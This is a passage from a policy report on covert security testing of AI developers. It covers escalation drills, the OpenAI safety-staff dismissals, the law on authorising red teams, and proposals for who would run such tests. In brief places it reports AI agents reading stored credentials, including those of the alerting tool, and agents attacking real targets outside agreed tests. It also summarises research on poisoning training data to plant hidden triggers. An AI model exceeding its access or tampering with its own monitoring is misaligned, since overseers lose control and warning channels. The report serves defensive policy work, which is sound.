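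A warning about a model also should not depend on channels that the model can read or alter. OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert in June. At least one drill should therefore test whether staff can reach the duty executive by phone when they cannot trust email, chat or the alert system.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

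Many warnings start with an employee rather than a monitoring tool. Employees decide whether to speak up based partly on what they think will happen to them if they do, an issue that became a public dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October it said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but it has not published the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

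The three give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and he replied publicly that "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

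In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press. They say they acted within the company's norms at the time and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang also says she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. The three fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and they ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

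Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence and the three have an obvious interest in being believed. But an employee who believes the company punished people for talking to evaluators may keep quiet even if that belief is false. If OpenAI is right about the misconduct, it still has good reason to publish clear rules to help staff distinguish a leak from a legitimate warning.

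The law offers such employees only limited reassurance. SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risks only for certain types of harm above a high threshold, such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. Someone with a vaguer or smaller worry, which may well be the first sign of a serious problem, depends more on the company's own channel.

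### Whether to plant a concern

A company could test its channel for staff concerns by having a volunteer submit an invented one, for example that a colleague had skipped a required safety check. This would show whether anybody answers, whether the concern reaches someone who can act on it, and whether an anonymous report stays anonymous. If reports often go unanswered, staff may already know, and fixing the problems a test finds could restore some of their confidence in the channel.

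But the people who receive concerns would learn that some are fake, and they might then question the next frightened employee more sceptically. An invented accusation could also hurt a real colleague, so the test concern should be purely technical and name nobody. The greatest danger is that staff come to see the exercise as a trap. If a company planted alarming information to see who took it to METR or a journalist, it would be testing loyalty, and staff would be unlikely to give it honest warnings afterwards.

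Planted technical alerts are therefore a much better starting point than planted concerns. Where trust is already low, as it may be at OpenAI after the dismissals, a planted concern would probably do more harm than good. If a developer does plant a concern, someone independent of management, such as a board committee, should approve the test and receive the results. Staff should also know in general terms that such tests happen.

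A trusted outsider can also examine the channel without deceiving anybody, by taking the real concerns reported in the past year, removing the names, and tracing when each one arrived, who read it and what they decided. This misses concerns that nobody reported, so the outsider should also ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they have kept any to themselves and why.

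## Whose permission the law requires

Entering a computer system without authorisation is a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, so a red team needs permission from someone with the power to grant it. At an AI developer, several organisations usually share that power. The company can give testers access to its own accounts, but a cloud provider may own the servers, a landlord may control the lobby, and some of the data may belong to customers.

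### Two laws against unauthorised access

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Among other things, it criminalises obtaining information by intentionally accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation. Protected computers include any used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, so nearly every machine at an AI developer qualifies. A first offence of this kind carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private financial gain or took information worth more than $5,000. A paid red team that copied real model weights without valid permission would probably meet both conditions. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so a failed break-in could also lead to charges.

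The Act also covers people who exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that breaking an employer's computer-use policy is not enough for this offence, according to *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. An employee who volunteers for an insider test therefore takes little risk under the Act by opening files her account already lets her open. She needs the company's written permission to try to get into areas closed to her.

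Victims can also sue if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year or suffered certain more serious kinds of harm. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards the $5,000. If a cloud provider's engineers spend 50 hours at $120 an hour tracing a red team that the provider never agreed to, the loss is $6,000 and the provider may have grounds to sue.

In the UK, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* sets a lower threshold. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function while intending to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt need not succeed or do any harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or ten for a separate offence that covers impairing a computer. The Act contains no general defence for people who meant well.

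The UK's Computer Misuse Act defines consent more precisely than the American law. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control "access of the kind in question" or has consent from somebody who is. A chief executive's signature therefore doesn't authorise access to a system that the company doesn't control. A tester who honestly believed that the signature was valid would lack the knowledge that section 1 requires for an offence, but might still have to explain that belief to the police.

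Consent also protects the people who equip the red team. Under section 3A, it is an offence to supply a program or data believing that somebody is likely to use it to commit one of the Act's main offences. A list of leaked passwords could count as such data. If the testers have valid consent, they commit no offence by using the list against the agreed systems, so the intelligence provider commits none by supplying it.

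Both laws apply across borders. The British Act applies if either the attacker or the target computer is in the UK, and the American one covers foreign computers whose use affects US commerce or communication. A team in London that attacks servers in Virginia needs permission that is valid under both laws.

AI agents sometimes attack real targets outside the exercise, as in the trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, and neither law addresses this problem directly. A tester who starts such an agent may not know about an unauthorised step when the agent takes it, but has good reason to expect that one might occur. It is unclear how a court would treat that tester. The client's permission would not cover a third party's system that the agent entered.

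### What official promises to researchers are worth

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to make that class of machines or services, or their users, safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing charges under the Act.

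This policy could help a red team that strays onto another company's server by mistake. But Crowell & Moring point out that it changed neither the Act nor anyone's right to sue, and that prosecutors may judge a researcher's good faith differently than the researcher does. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who can bring charges under their own laws on hacking, trespass or burglary. The department can also withdraw it without Congress's approval. The announcement is now in the department's web archive with a warning that it may be outdated, so testers should check the current prosecutors' manual. The 2024 edition of the Act on govinfo lists no amendment after October 2020.

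In the King's Speech of May 2026, the British government promised to update the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill, according to *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* by CyberUp Campaign, a group that lobbies for the reform. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* reports that the government still expected to make the change in that bill when the House of Lords later debated a separate cyber security bill.

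The planned defence is narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the proposals, reports that it would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people hold it. They would have to do the work personally, and the proposals don't mention AI agents. The government is reportedly worried that a broader defence would protect criminals, and the Home Office says it is still refining the plan.

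A red team could hardly use such a defence, because its main work is trying to get further after it has found a vulnerability. A red team with complete consent also does not need one. The reform matters more to outsiders who test a company uninvited, but the current proposal would not change the legal position of most of them.

### An arrest in an Iowa courthouse

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences. Coalfire's testers were Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, who say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the Judicial Branch authorised physical tests at five locations.

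Shortly after midnight one night in September, the testers set off an alarm inside the Dallas County courthouse. Sheriff's deputies arrived and looked at the testers' papers. According to Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, a statement on the testers' side of the case, six officers told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had the testers arrested. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) recounts that he insisted he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else could authorise such work.

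Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, a felony. The Judicial Branch then made their position worse. It confirmed that it had hired Coalfire but said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. In October prosecutors reduced the charge to trespass. They dropped it before the trial planned for the following April, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*.

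The testers sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000. The testers regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised, but Leonard still maintained that they had broken the law. The payment suggests that the county saw a serious risk of losing, but the settlement did not decide who had the power to let testers into the courthouse.

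The permission was flawed because the client ran the courts but did not clearly control the building, and because it understood the agreed methods differently from the testers, or at least said so afterwards. An AI developer testing a rented office or data centre could make both mistakes. The Justice Department's later policy would not have helped the two men, because theirs was a state case about a building.

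### What a written authorisation should contain

Neither the American nor the British Act prescribes a form for consent, so its contents depend on what a tester may have to prove, perhaps to a police officer at night. Ostrey, the imaginary AI developer from the escalation drill, might include the following points.

| Point | What Ostrey's letter contains | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
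| Testers | Their names and firm, and the AI agents they may run | Ostrey denies that it authorised a particular person or tool |
| Systems and places | Each server group, account and address, with its owner | The testers enter something that Ostrey doesn't control |
| Methods | Lockpicking and false calls allowed; no broken doors or impersonation of police | Ostrey later says that it never expected forced entry |
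| Data | Planted files only; what to do on seeing anything else | A tester reads customers' conversations |
| Dates | Start, end and permitted hours for physical entry | The permission has run out on the night of an arrest |
| Signatures | Ostrey's senior lawyer, the cloud provider and the landlord | A third party says that nobody asked it |
| Contacts | Two control team members who answer the phone at any hour | Police can't check whether the letter is genuine |

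The lawyer who signs should also confirm in writing that she has the authority to do so. Testers should read the list of owners with some suspicion, because they could be arrested if it is wrong. If Ostrey cannot show who controls a building or server, the testers should leave it out of the test.

The police do not have to believe a letter authorizing the test. Before a physical test, the control team could tell one senior local police officer in confidence and ask who controls the site. This might have exposed the disagreement in Iowa before the break-in. Telling an officer slightly raises the risk of a leak, but arresting the testers would also reveal the test.

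### Permissions a developer cannot give alone

Cloud providers are the first whose permission matters, because the developer's most valuable files are often on their machines. The large providers publish standing rules that let customers test the systems they rent, but these rules typically exclude equipment that all customers share and attacks that flood a service with traffic. A twelve-week covert test that copies a terabyte to an outside server goes well beyond what the rules were written for, so the developer should get specific consent. It can ask the provider's lawyers and a single security manager without telling the provider's own defenders.

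Software suppliers are more numerous. If the developer runs a supplier's program on its own servers, the developer controls those servers, although the licence may forbid some kinds of testing. If the supplier runs the program as an online service, the developer does not control the servers, which may also hold the data of thousands of other customers. The same limit applies to bug bounties. Anthropic could invite Cathedral to attack Anthropic's systems, but it could not by itself authorise attacks on a supplier's.

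Whenever an AI developer renews a supplier contract, it could add permission for tests, as the ECB advises banks to do. This would gradually solve the problem, except with very large suppliers for which the developer is a minor customer. If such a supplier refuses, the control team can give the testers a leg-up, such as an account they would otherwise have gained through the supplier's program.

The landlord usually controls the lobby, the lifts and the guards, while the tenant controls its own offices. A tester who slips past reception may therefore be trespassing on the landlord's property before reaching the client's. Written consent from the landlord's head office covers the areas the landlord controls but not the other tenants' floors, so the testers should stay off those.

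Customers don't control the developer's computers, so their consent is rarely necessary for the break-in itself. But the developer may have promised them that only certain people can see their data, and companies that use its models may have given it information about their own clients. The easiest solution is to set up fake customer accounts and make those the target.

Employing people doesn't give a company the right to let testers attack their personal phones, home networks or private email accounts. Each employee would have to agree, and asking would reveal the test. Real attackers use these routes, so excluding them makes the test less realistic. The control team can partly compensate by issuing a company laptop and treating it as already compromised.

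### What TIBER-EU leaves to the lawyers

Before an authority adopts the TIBER-EU framework, the ECB wants it to check that the methods don't break national or European law. It also tells the organisation under test to get its own legal analysis. It names five kinds of activity that need special care:

- collecting public information about the organisation and its suppliers, employees and customers
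- collecting data about them from other sources, such as government platforms and criminal markets
- gathering account details and passwords from employees and service providers
- sending people into the organisation under a pretext
- deceiving staff by email, by phone or in person.

The ECB writes that a contract and the organisation's full consent will resolve many of the legal concerns, which implies that some will remain. Suppose, for example, that the intelligence provider finds a researcher's old password in a leaked collection. The developer can let the testers try it on her work account but not on her private email, even though people often reuse passwords and a criminal would check. If the provider has to buy the collection, it may be paying a criminal, which a contract with the developer can't make lawful.

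A developer's permission also doesn't cover every pretext. The developer can let a tester pose as an air-conditioning engineer, but posing as a police officer is a crime in many countries whatever the developer has signed. Testers should also invent a maintenance company rather than use the name and uniform of a real one, which hasn't agreed to the test.

The ECB wants the contract with the testers to cover compensation if something goes wrong, the destruction of data, and the duty to report any breach. The testers must protect confidential information at least as strictly as the organisation does. The contract determines who pays for an accident, but it cannot protect a tester from prosecution or take away a third party's right to sue.

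### Personal data, conversations and works councils

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for handling personal data, and a covert test produces a lot of it. Logs may show who clicked on a link, opened a door or ignored an alarm. Employees' consent is a poor basis because they can rarely refuse their employer freely, and nobody can specifically consent to a secret test. Companies usually rely instead on their "legitimate interest" in security, which they have to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Collecting only what the test needs, removing names early and setting a deletion date help to justify the test.

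The testers also need a contract that limits them to the developer's instructions. If the developer handles data for business customers, it may need their permission to give another firm access to that data. When a customer signs up, the developer can ask for general permission to use security testers, long before anyone has chosen a test date.

US federal law normally lets testers record their own calls to a helpdesk, because it requires only one participant's consent. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call, so a tester there should take notes instead. Intercepting live conversations between other people is legally riskier almost everywhere. A developer generally has much more freedom to let testers search messages already stored in its own systems, but a test should seldom require this, because testers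 can show that they have access to an executive's mailbox by finding a message planted there.

In some European countries, staff representatives must also agree. In Germany, for example, works councils elected by employees must agree before an employer introduces or uses technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. A phishing test that records individual clicks may well fall under this rule. A developer that ignores the council could face a court order to stop, and would annoy employees whose trust it needs.

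The developer can negotiate a standing agreement with the council that specifies which tests may take place and what data the testers collect, and guarantees that nobody loses a job over the results. Individual tests then need no further announcement, so the whole council does not have to know the date, which would spoil the test. If the council insists on a check, one member could join the control team under a duty of secrecy. The agreement would also give staff the general notice that such tests happen.

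### Foreign testers, government customers and investors

US export rules complicate the choice of testers. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national who lacks US permanent residence can count as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. The developer may then need a government licence, even if the tester has promised confidentiality. The government changes its lists of controlled technology from time to time, and these lists determine which of a developer's weights, code and chip designs are controlled.

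The developer can choose testers who need no licence, apply for one early, or keep controlled material out of the test. Dummy weights made of random data can safely be shown to anyone, but the defences around them may reveal controlled technology, and testers may find more by accident. A foreign red team may also need permission to bring some of its attack tools, since export control lists cover certain kinds of intrusion software.

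Government customers can impose further conditions. If a developer runs models for a defence agency, testers may need security clearances and the agency's approval before they access those systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act separately prohibits accessing non-public government computers without authorisation, so the developer's own signature may not be enough to authorise testing on a machine reserved for an agency. Standard clauses in US defence contracts give contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects protected information. To prevent a test from being reported as a real incident, the developer could tell one contracting official beforehand or exclude government systems from the test.

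Publicly traded companies also have duties to investors. Anthropic became one in November 2026, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important. An authorised test is not such an incident, but it becomes one if the testers discover a real intruder or cause serious damage. The company could not extend the deadline to keep the test secret.

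A bad result is harder to classify. If testers steal the dummy weights within a week, the company has lost nothing and need not publish how they did it. But it could mislead investors if it kept describing the theft of its weights as a remote possibility, so its lawyers should read the test report before they approve the next description of its risks. Control team members and testers who learn of a serious, unpublished weakness should not trade in the company's shares until the company has disclosed the weakness or it no longer matters.

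These duties overlap with the need for consent at Anthropic, because Amazon and Google have invested in the company and also supply it with computing power. To get their permission for a test, Anthropic would have to tell two shareholders something other investors don't know. A confidentiality agreement that also bars trading on the information should deal with this.

### Where a contract is enough

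| Obstacle | Can a contract remove it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own systems | Yes | A signatory with real authority |
| Cloud providers, suppliers and landlords | Yes, if each of them agrees | A narrower test if one refuses |
| Promises to customers | Mostly | Planted accounts in place of real ones |
| Employees' private devices and accounts | Only with each person's consent | In practice, leaving them out |
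| Data protection law | No, though it requires some contracts | A legal basis and limits on the data |
| Recording and interception | Only where the right people consent | Notes and planted messages |
| Works councils | Yes, by an agreement with the council | Time to negotiate |
| Export controls | No | A licence, or a different choice of testers |
| Government contracts | Often, if the agency agrees | Clearances for secret systems |
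| Duties to investors | No | Legal review of the results |
| A test without the developer's consent | No | Legislation |

A developer that wants a test can therefore overcome most of the obstacles with preparation and without new legislation, although the slowest third party may determine the timetable. A first test could cover only systems and buildings that the developer controls, while its lawyers add testing clauses to other contracts as they come up for renewal.

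If an important party refuses permission, legislation is needed to authorise the test. The offences in the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* don't apply to conduct that another law authorises or requires, so Parliament could permit a test without amending the Act. The American Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and US intelligence agencies. That exemption might cover a test by one of these agencies if another law authorised it, but a private red team hired by the developer could not rely on it.

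Even then, the permission would apply only in the country that granted it. A British law could protect testers from prosecution in London, but if the developer's weights were on a server in Virginia, the testers would still need consent that an American court would accept.

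## Who would order the tests, run them and see the results

Even with every permission in place, somebody has to choose the testers, approve the scope and read the report. A developer could use its own staff, hire an auditor, follow a regulator's orders as banks do, or let government hackers attack it. The choice affects how good the attack is and whether outsiders have reason to believe the result.

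### Four ways to organise a test

| Who runs the test | Independence | Skill | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own red team | Low, since managers set the scope and see the results first | Knows the systems well, but defenders learn its habits | No outsider learns anything, though colleagues may notice | Lowest |
| A private auditor hired by the company | Depends on the contract | Good at examining controls; may need to hire attackers | One more firm holds the findings | Moderate |
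| Hired testers under a regulator's orders | High, if the regulator can reject the scope and the testers | High, if enough qualified firms exist | The testers and the regulator hold the findings | High, mostly for the company |
| A government's own team | Independent of the company, but not of politics | Potentially the highest | The state can classify the findings, but learns how to get in | High, mostly for taxpayers |

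An in-house team is the obvious choice for monthly escalation drills and checks on access rights, which happen too often to justify hiring outside testers. But defenders get used to an in-house team, as those in the SILENTSHIELD test had before it began. A manager embarrassed by a bad result may also not pass it on. The company can partly prevent this by having the team report to a board committee instead of the security chief.

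Hiring an auditor makes the test more independent only if the auditor is free to choose what to examine and to report what it finds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about firms that review controls they helped to design and narrow reviews that customers mistake for a general endorsement. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who may do this work could benefit her, but the problems she describes are plausible. She also points out that experts in AI models and experts in internal controls have different skills, and that neither group can automatically assess everything. Breaking into a live network unnoticed requires yet another skill, so many auditors would have to hire a red team and check its work.

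If a regulator orders the tests, the company can still pay the testers, as banks do, but it can't quietly dismiss them or exclude its weakest system from the tests without the regulator's agreement.

Government hackers can imitate an attack by a hostile state better than anyone else available. But a government also buys from AI developers, regulates them and sometimes has disputes with them. Its best hackers are scarce, and a twelve-week test would take them away from their intelligence work.

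The choice between these arrangements probably won't depend on cost. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, a red team of six would cost $720,000 for twelve weeks. Threat intelligence and the control team's time would add to this. The $720,000 is less than 0.15% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which Illinois will require AI developers to undergo audits. It may be harder to find six people with the right skills and no conflict of interest than to pay them.

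### Intelligence agencies outside, specialist firms inside

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose combining government and private testers. They are mainly concerned with attackers who secretly change a model rather than steal it. An attacker might make the model less capable ("sabotage") or make it serve the attacker's interests ("subversion"). They cite research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A company could therefore protect its weights from theft and still release a model that someone has tampered with.

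In such an attack, the attacker usually breaks into the company's systems first and then interferes with the training. Ordinary red teams are good at breaking in but rarely know much about training, while specialists in attacking models may lack the methods of a state's hackers. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore split the test rather than look for the rare team that can do both.

Teams from the US intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, the computing clusters and the development systems. Separately, specialist firms would assume that an attacker already had some access and try to corrupt a model. The paper names Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits as candidates. These firms would work on isolated clusters with replica training systems and representative saved copies of models, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions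 of dollars of computing.

The specialist firms would start with every advantage, including full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. They would get less help in each later round, until the results showed how strong the defences must be for the defenders to catch them. In a bank's test, by contrast, the red team starts with little and gets help only when it is stuck. Starting with full access is sensible for a young field because any failure by the team is then useful evidence about the defence. Without help, the team might have failed only for lack of time.

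The programme would begin with one or two large companies as volunteers and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, the government could make participation compulsory for developers whose federal contracts exceed a certain value or that it designates as critical infrastructure. The three to five volunteers would already include many of the leading American developers, so the requirement would matter most for a company that had refused to volunteer. Such a company could avoid the contract rule by giving up federal work, but the government could still designate it as critical infrastructure.

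Banerjee and Aarne admit that their plan to use replicas sacrifices some realism for safety, and they are not confident that replicas are realistic enough. They also don't know how to test attacks on the earliest and largest stage of training. Later training may erase the planted behaviour, so testing an attack on a half-finished model might not show whether it would work on the finished one. If the behaviour survived in a real model and the company could not remove it, the company might have to restart training at enormous cost.

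A replica also makes it hard to measure how staff react, because engineers who know a cluster is a replica have no reason to worry about it. The company could make up for this by sending the replica's alerts to the normal on-call staff, labelled as if they came from a small real run, much like the decoy run in Ostrey's escalation drill.

Splitting the test would miss failures of communication between the two stages. For example, the network team might notice an intruder near the training data on Monday, but the people who check the data might use it on Wednesday without having heard about the intruder. The agency's team could test for this by leaving a harmless marked file among the new data. The control team would remove the file before training began, and could then check whether the network team's warning had reached the people in charge of the data.

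The paper does not specify whether the defenders would know about the exercises in advance. The proposed exercises are modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, in which most participants had no warning, so unannounced exercises would fit the plan.

### What finance has that AI lacks

The ECB describes TIBER-EU as "entity-agnostic and sector-agnostic", and nothing in it prevents an authority from using it for AI developers. The authority's board would formally adopt the framework and publish a document listing the target sectors and the staff responsible. It would also inform a knowledge centre at the ECB, which checks that national versions are compatible. The ECB advises authorities to consult central banks, supervisors, intelligence agencies and ministries at the start.

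All of this assumes an authority that supervises the companies it tests. A bank supervisor can order a test, reject the scope, demand a repeat and follow up on repairs for years. It already knows the bank and can usually tell whether an excuse is plausible. No American body has comparable powers over AI developers' security. Without such powers, an authority could still test developers that volunteered, but they could withdraw as soon as the test became embarrassing.

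Finance also has a pool of experienced testers. If an AI regulator copied the EU's requirement of five earlier assignments and counted only covert tests of AI developers, perhaps no firm would qualify. For the first few years, it would be better to count tests of banks and cloud companies too, because much of an attacker's route to a model's weights runs through ordinary office networks and servers. The red team could add one or two people who know how companies train and store models.

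Conflicts of interest would further shrink the pool of suitable testers. Mandiant, one of the best-known security firms, belongs to Google, which competes with OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic. Other testers advise AI developers, sell them software or hope to work for them. Because there are so few large developers, the same testers might also attack several of them and carry ideas from one to the next, even unintentionally.

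Smaller developers might need a lighter version. In 2024 UK regulators introduced STAR-FS, a companion to CBEST that extends this kind of testing to more financial firms, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). An AI regulator could likewise reserve the full twelve-week attack for companies with the most dangerous models and offer the others shorter tests.

### Instruments that already exist

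Three existing arrangements provide for outside checks on AI developers, but none of them explicitly requires a covert test.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the outside examiner | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | The company | An independent board committee |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law; yearly audits from 2028 | The company, under rules on independence | State officials and the public, with redactions |
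| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; signing the code is voluntary | The company for its own reviews; the European Commission for official evaluations | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most |

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. A company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

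The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

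The accord also does not define who may act as auditor or what counts as independent, which is Desai's main criticism. A company would keep its promise whether it hired a team to spend months attacking its monitoring or a firm to read its policies for a week.

The accord is better suited to testing escalation than weight security, because the controls it describes mainly concern models that behave dangerously or get into systems they should not reach. An auditor who has to establish whether monitoring works could plant a warning and see what happens to it. The companies are writing their minimum standards now, so this would be a convenient time to add a target, such as getting every severe alert within an hour to somebody with the power to stop the activity. The auditor could then use unannounced drills to check whether the target is met. A company could adopt the target and the drills without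 waiting for the other five.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The yearly audits begin a year later. The law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, has stricter rules on auditors than the accord. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Auditors must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. They get access to all the materials they reasonably need, but the developer may require them to read documents on its premises and forbid copying.

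Access to materials doesn't give the auditor permission to attack, and the auditor's job is to check whether the developer complies with the law. However, the law also requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders, and how it responds to serious incidents. If a developer committed in its framework to a covert test every three years, the auditor would have to check whether it had undergone the test. Breaking that commitment could cost the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

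This would make covert tests enforceable without a new law, but only at companies that volunteer for them. Being enforceable also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave the promise out. The state could help by explaining how it would treat a company that postponed a test for a good reason, such as a real attack.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them and their physical infrastructure adequately. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and can demand access, including to source code. It has also been able to impose fines since August 2026. These powers are meant for examining models and probably do not cover a surprise attack on a company's network. It would be easier to amend the code of practice, which already calls for red-teaming and independent security reviews. At the next revision, the drafters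 could require at least some of the red-teaming to be covert and the report to go to the AI Office.

### Proposals that would need a new law

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals on advanced AI, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. No regulator currently has this authority over American AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would provide the most outside scrutiny because it would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

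A resident evaluator would know the company well enough to notice if a covert test's scope was unrealistic. But someone who works beside the defenders every day might give the test away, so another official should probably serve as the authority's test manager.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Several escalation drills would fit into that pause. In a bank's test, the covert attack alone lasts at least 84 days and preparation takes months, so a full test would fit only if the preparation were already complete. Such a law would cover Anthropic, which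 makes Amodei's support useful but also gives him an interest in the details.

If Congress passed an audit requirement, it might replace the one in Illinois. The state law lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, if the state has designated those rules as at least equivalent and they require independent audits. A voluntary accord would probably not qualify.

### Why the parties distrust each other

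A company's most immediate worry is that outsiders will see the findings. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Cooley suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A company might therefore ask its lawyers to commission the red team. That could encourage testers to write frankly, but it could also keep the regulator from learning what they found. An agreement on a covert test should specify in advance which report the regulator will receive, regardless of how the lawyers handle the drafts.

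Companies also have reason to fear that officials would use the results politically. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the White House task force. The intelligence director oversees agencies whose hackers might run the tests, and the FTC can take action against companies that mislead customers about their security. A developer in a dispute with the government, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon earlier in 2026, might expect a damaging finding to appear in the press at a bad moment. Even if no official planned this, the developer's lawyers would have to consider it before agreeing to a test.

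Separating the people who run tests from the people who impose penalties would reduce this fear. The EU already encourages a similar separation in banking, and American aviation goes further. Pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported promptly. A law on AI testing could similarly protect a company from fines for a weakness that a covert test finds, if the company repairs it on time. The protection should not cover a company that hid the weakness or warned its defenders of the test.

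Governments worry that a company will prepare for the test and look more secure than it usually is, as the guard company at Y-12 reportedly did. An AI developer could put extra analysts on duty for the twelve weeks or quietly move its weakest storage system out of the test's scope.

An authority can make this harder by choosing the targets itself, as UK regulators do, and by picking the starting date at short notice from a period of several months. After the test, it can compare the duty rosters and security settings with those of the previous three months. If the night shift had doubled just before the attack began, the company would have to explain why.

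A government team would not remove the distrust. Officials would believe its results more readily, but the company would be letting a powerful customer learn how to get into its systems. Banerjee and Aarne hope to build trust by starting with volunteers. That seems right, because a first test that goes badly wrong or leaks would discourage other developers. A private red team approved by both sides, with an official as test manager, is probably a more acceptable start than a government team. Intelligence agencies could provide information about likely attackers without carrying out the attack.

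### What to publish

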